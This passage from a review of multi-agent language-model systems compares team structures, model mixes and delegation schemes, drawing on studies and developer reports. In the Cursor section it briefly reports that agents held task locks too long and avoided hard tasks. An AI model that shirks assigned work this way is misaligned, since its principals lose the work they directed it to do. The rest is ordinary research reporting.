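The study used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. It put this error amplification at 17.2 times for independent teams, 7.8 for debating teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for orchestrated teams. These figures don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, 52% for debating teams and 54% for orchestrated teams.

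In 24.1% of cases, independent agents left out facts they had already established, about as often as single agents did. Orchestrated teams did so in only 8.3%. Orchestration also reduced contradictions, from 16.8% with independent agents to 9.1%. A lead agent that checks the work therefore catches some errors. But orchestrated teams needed almost four times as many rounds of reasoning as a single agent, which offset much of the benefit. Hybrid teams add a second channel of communication, and this created new problems. They had the most coordination failures, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for orchestrated teams.

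### Newer models and larger teams

Kim and colleagues repeated the web research test with three newer models. The table shows success rates.

| Model | One agent | Independent | Debating | Orchestrated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 40% | 48% | 40% |

Debating and orchestrated teams still did best, but working independently no longer lowered the Gemini models' performance. The study's formula had correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the cases held back from the original data. For these three models, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, but they did best for none of them. Its predictions may therefore not hold for new models.

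Adding agents also stops helping at some point. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then declined, while debating teams built from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. But total token use kept rising with team size, and low use per agent doesn't show that the team produced better software. Neither result shows whether agents in larger teams leave work to one another.

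### Who should lead a mixed team

Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models on web research. They made the strong model the lead in some orchestrated teams and used it for the workers in others.

| Strong and weak model | Strong lead, weak workers | Weak lead, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
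| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

In all three pairs, the strong model was more useful as a worker than as the lead. With 100 questions, each gap could be due to chance, but the direction makes sense because the workers do the searching, and even a capable lead can't report a fact that no worker found.

With OpenAI and Google models, mixed orchestrated teams scored 13 to 19 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the strong model. The result for Claude is unclear because the paper gives two scores for the all-strong team, 32% and about 43%, so the mixed team with the weak lead was either 10 points better or about as good. In debating teams, where no agent leads, mixing models changed the score by at most 6 points in either direction.

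These trials varied which agent led, but not which spoke or acted first, and no agent had a stake of its own. They therefore don't test contract theory's advice to put the low-cost agent last in a sequence or at the top of a ranking of bonuses. They do suggest that a principal shouldn't automatically give the most capable agent the highest rank.

### Developers on research and coding

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) makes the strongest case by a developer for parallel agents. In this system, a lead agent plans the research and starts several others, which search at the same time and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the agents divided up the companies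 and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

This seems to conflict with the web research results above, where orchestration made no difference on average. Differences in token use probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. The team therefore used almost four times as many tokens as one agent, whereas Kim and colleagues held the total constant. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in Anthropic's results. Parallel agents may thus help mainly by letting a system use more tokens on a question than one agent can.

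Running three to five workers in parallel, each making several searches at once, also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But early versions duplicated work when the lead's instructions were vague. When asked about a semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. More detailed instructions reduced the overlap. The lead also waited for every worker in a batch to finish, so one slow worker could hold up the rest.

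Anthropic warned that most coding suits parallel agents less well, because fewer parts of it are independent. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, went further the same month and advised developers not to build teams of parallel agents. It argued that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents working separately can't see one another's. In its example, one agent builds the background for a simple bird game in the style of a different game, and another builds a bird that doesn't match it. Cognition recommended a single agent that works through the task in order and keeps the full history in view.

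Cognition gave examples rather than measurements, but the software repair results support its position, since every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent. The main evidence against it came about eight months later, when Carlini reported on the 16 agents that wrote a C compiler. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor. According to Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed and called the result "a competent textbook implementation".

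The project shows that parallel agents can produce a large working program. It doesn't show that 16 agents did better than one would have with the same budget, because nobody ran that comparison. It also supports part of Cognition's argument, since the agents got in one another's way as soon as they faced a single large task. Carlini got them moving again by making the task divisible instead of putting the agents in order. He had an established compiler build most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different subset.

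Cursor's developers reached a similar view after trying several schemes. They first gave agents equal status and used locks to stop two from taking the same task. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Optimistic checking removed the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard tasks. The developers then separated planners, which explore the code and create tasks, from workers, which complete assigned tasks. This let hundreds of agents work on one project for weeks.

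When the developers split a group of equal agents into planners, who assigned the work, and workers, who did it, the agents stopped avoiding hard tasks. This is suggestive evidence about incentives, but the developers also changed the agents' instructions, so clearer instructions alone could explain the improvement. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor varied what an agent stood to gain.

### The first offer against the better offer

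The order in which an agent receives other agents' proposals can also affect which one it chooses. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents for customers buy from agents for businesses. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. The researchers estimated that responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

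A principal that lets an agent pick among proposals as they arrive may therefore be unintentionally rewarding speed. If sellers learn of this, a seller gains more from a faster model than from a better offer. The experiment measured how buyers choose, not how sellers would respond over time. A deadline removes the reward for speed, as it does for conflicting edits. But a buyer may still favour whichever proposal it reads first, so the principal should also shuffle the proposals.

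### Learning who should do the work

A principal can train a program to choose an order instead of fixing one in advance. Earlier work in reinforcement learning mostly concerned the order in which agents learn, not the order in which they act. If several agents update their behaviour at once, each adapts to what the others used to do. In *Order Matters* (2023), Xihuai Wang and others updated the agents one at a time, so each could take account of those already updated. They also chose the sequence deliberately, because it affects how well the group learns.

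In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) trained a coordinator to decide which of three language models should answer each question. The models were the strong and expensive Nemotron 3 Ultra, Llama 3.2 3B, and the small and cheap Llama 3.2 1B. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems also used to test ALIGN. They trained only the coordinator, which earned points for correct answers and lost points for computing costs, each handoff, and failing a question three times.

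They tried two rules. Under the first, work could pass only down a fixed chain. Ultra could answer a question or pass it to the 3B model, which could answer it or pass it to the 1B model. Under the second, the coordinator could start any combination of models, and each could answer or pass the question to either of the others. The table compares both rules with always using Ultra on the same questions.

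| Rule | Score | Accuracy | Cost per 32 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ultra | 23.3 | 97.1% | $0.068 |
| Fixed chain | 28.7 | 98.6% | $0.024 |
| Free delegation | 25.2 | 96.1% | $0.043 |

The fixed chain was both cheapest and most accurate, but not necessarily because a chain is a better way to divide the work. Free delegation allowed nearly everything the chain did, with at most a 5% fee for starting a model directly, so a perfect coordinator should have done about as well under either rule. However, the coordinator had to learn about 189 combinations of actions under free delegation, compared with three routes in the chain, in the same number of training rounds. A restricted order can therefore help just by being easier to learn.

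The accuracy figures also depend on the system knowing whether each answer was correct. After a wrong answer, the coordinator could try another model, up to three attempts in total. Outside a test, the system would need another way to detect wrong answers. The prices were invented, and the models' answers had been stored in advance. The three models could not refuse work, so this part of the study measures only performance.

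### Learning to pay for help

Lu and colleagues also studied whether agents with separate payoffs will help each other. In one example, agent A can first give up 0.1 to give agent B 1, and B can then give A 9 at no cost to itself. If B can respond to what A did, there is an equilibrium in which A helps and B rewards it. A then earns 8.9 on average and B earns 6, including 5 that B receives either way. If B's choice can't depend on A's, B never earns more than 5 in equilibrium. As in Winter's model of sequential work, an agent that sees an earlier action can reward it. But B gains nothing by rewarding A, so there is also an equilibrium in which neither helps.

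In one experiment, two simple learning programs took turns for 20 steps. On its turn, a program could give up 1 point to give the other 100. Each program learned only from its own score. After 5,000 rounds of training, neither ever helped, and both scored zero. Each could see whose turn it was and how many steps had passed, but not whether the other had helped before, so it had no way to reward past help.

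In a second version, each program started with one token of virtual money. Before each turn, the other program could pay a token for help, and the contract then required the active program to help. The tokens added nothing to the score. Both programs learned to pay every time. Each helped on all 10 of its turns and received help 10 times, for a score of 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990.

This experiment tests incentives, since each program pursued its own score and the rules changed what it gained by cooperating. But the programs learned to buy help under an enforced contract, so a program that had been paid could not refuse to help. The result doesn't show that payment would persuade an agent free to take the token and do nothing. The programs were also much simpler than language models, so it is an open question whether language-model agents would respond to such contracts the same way.
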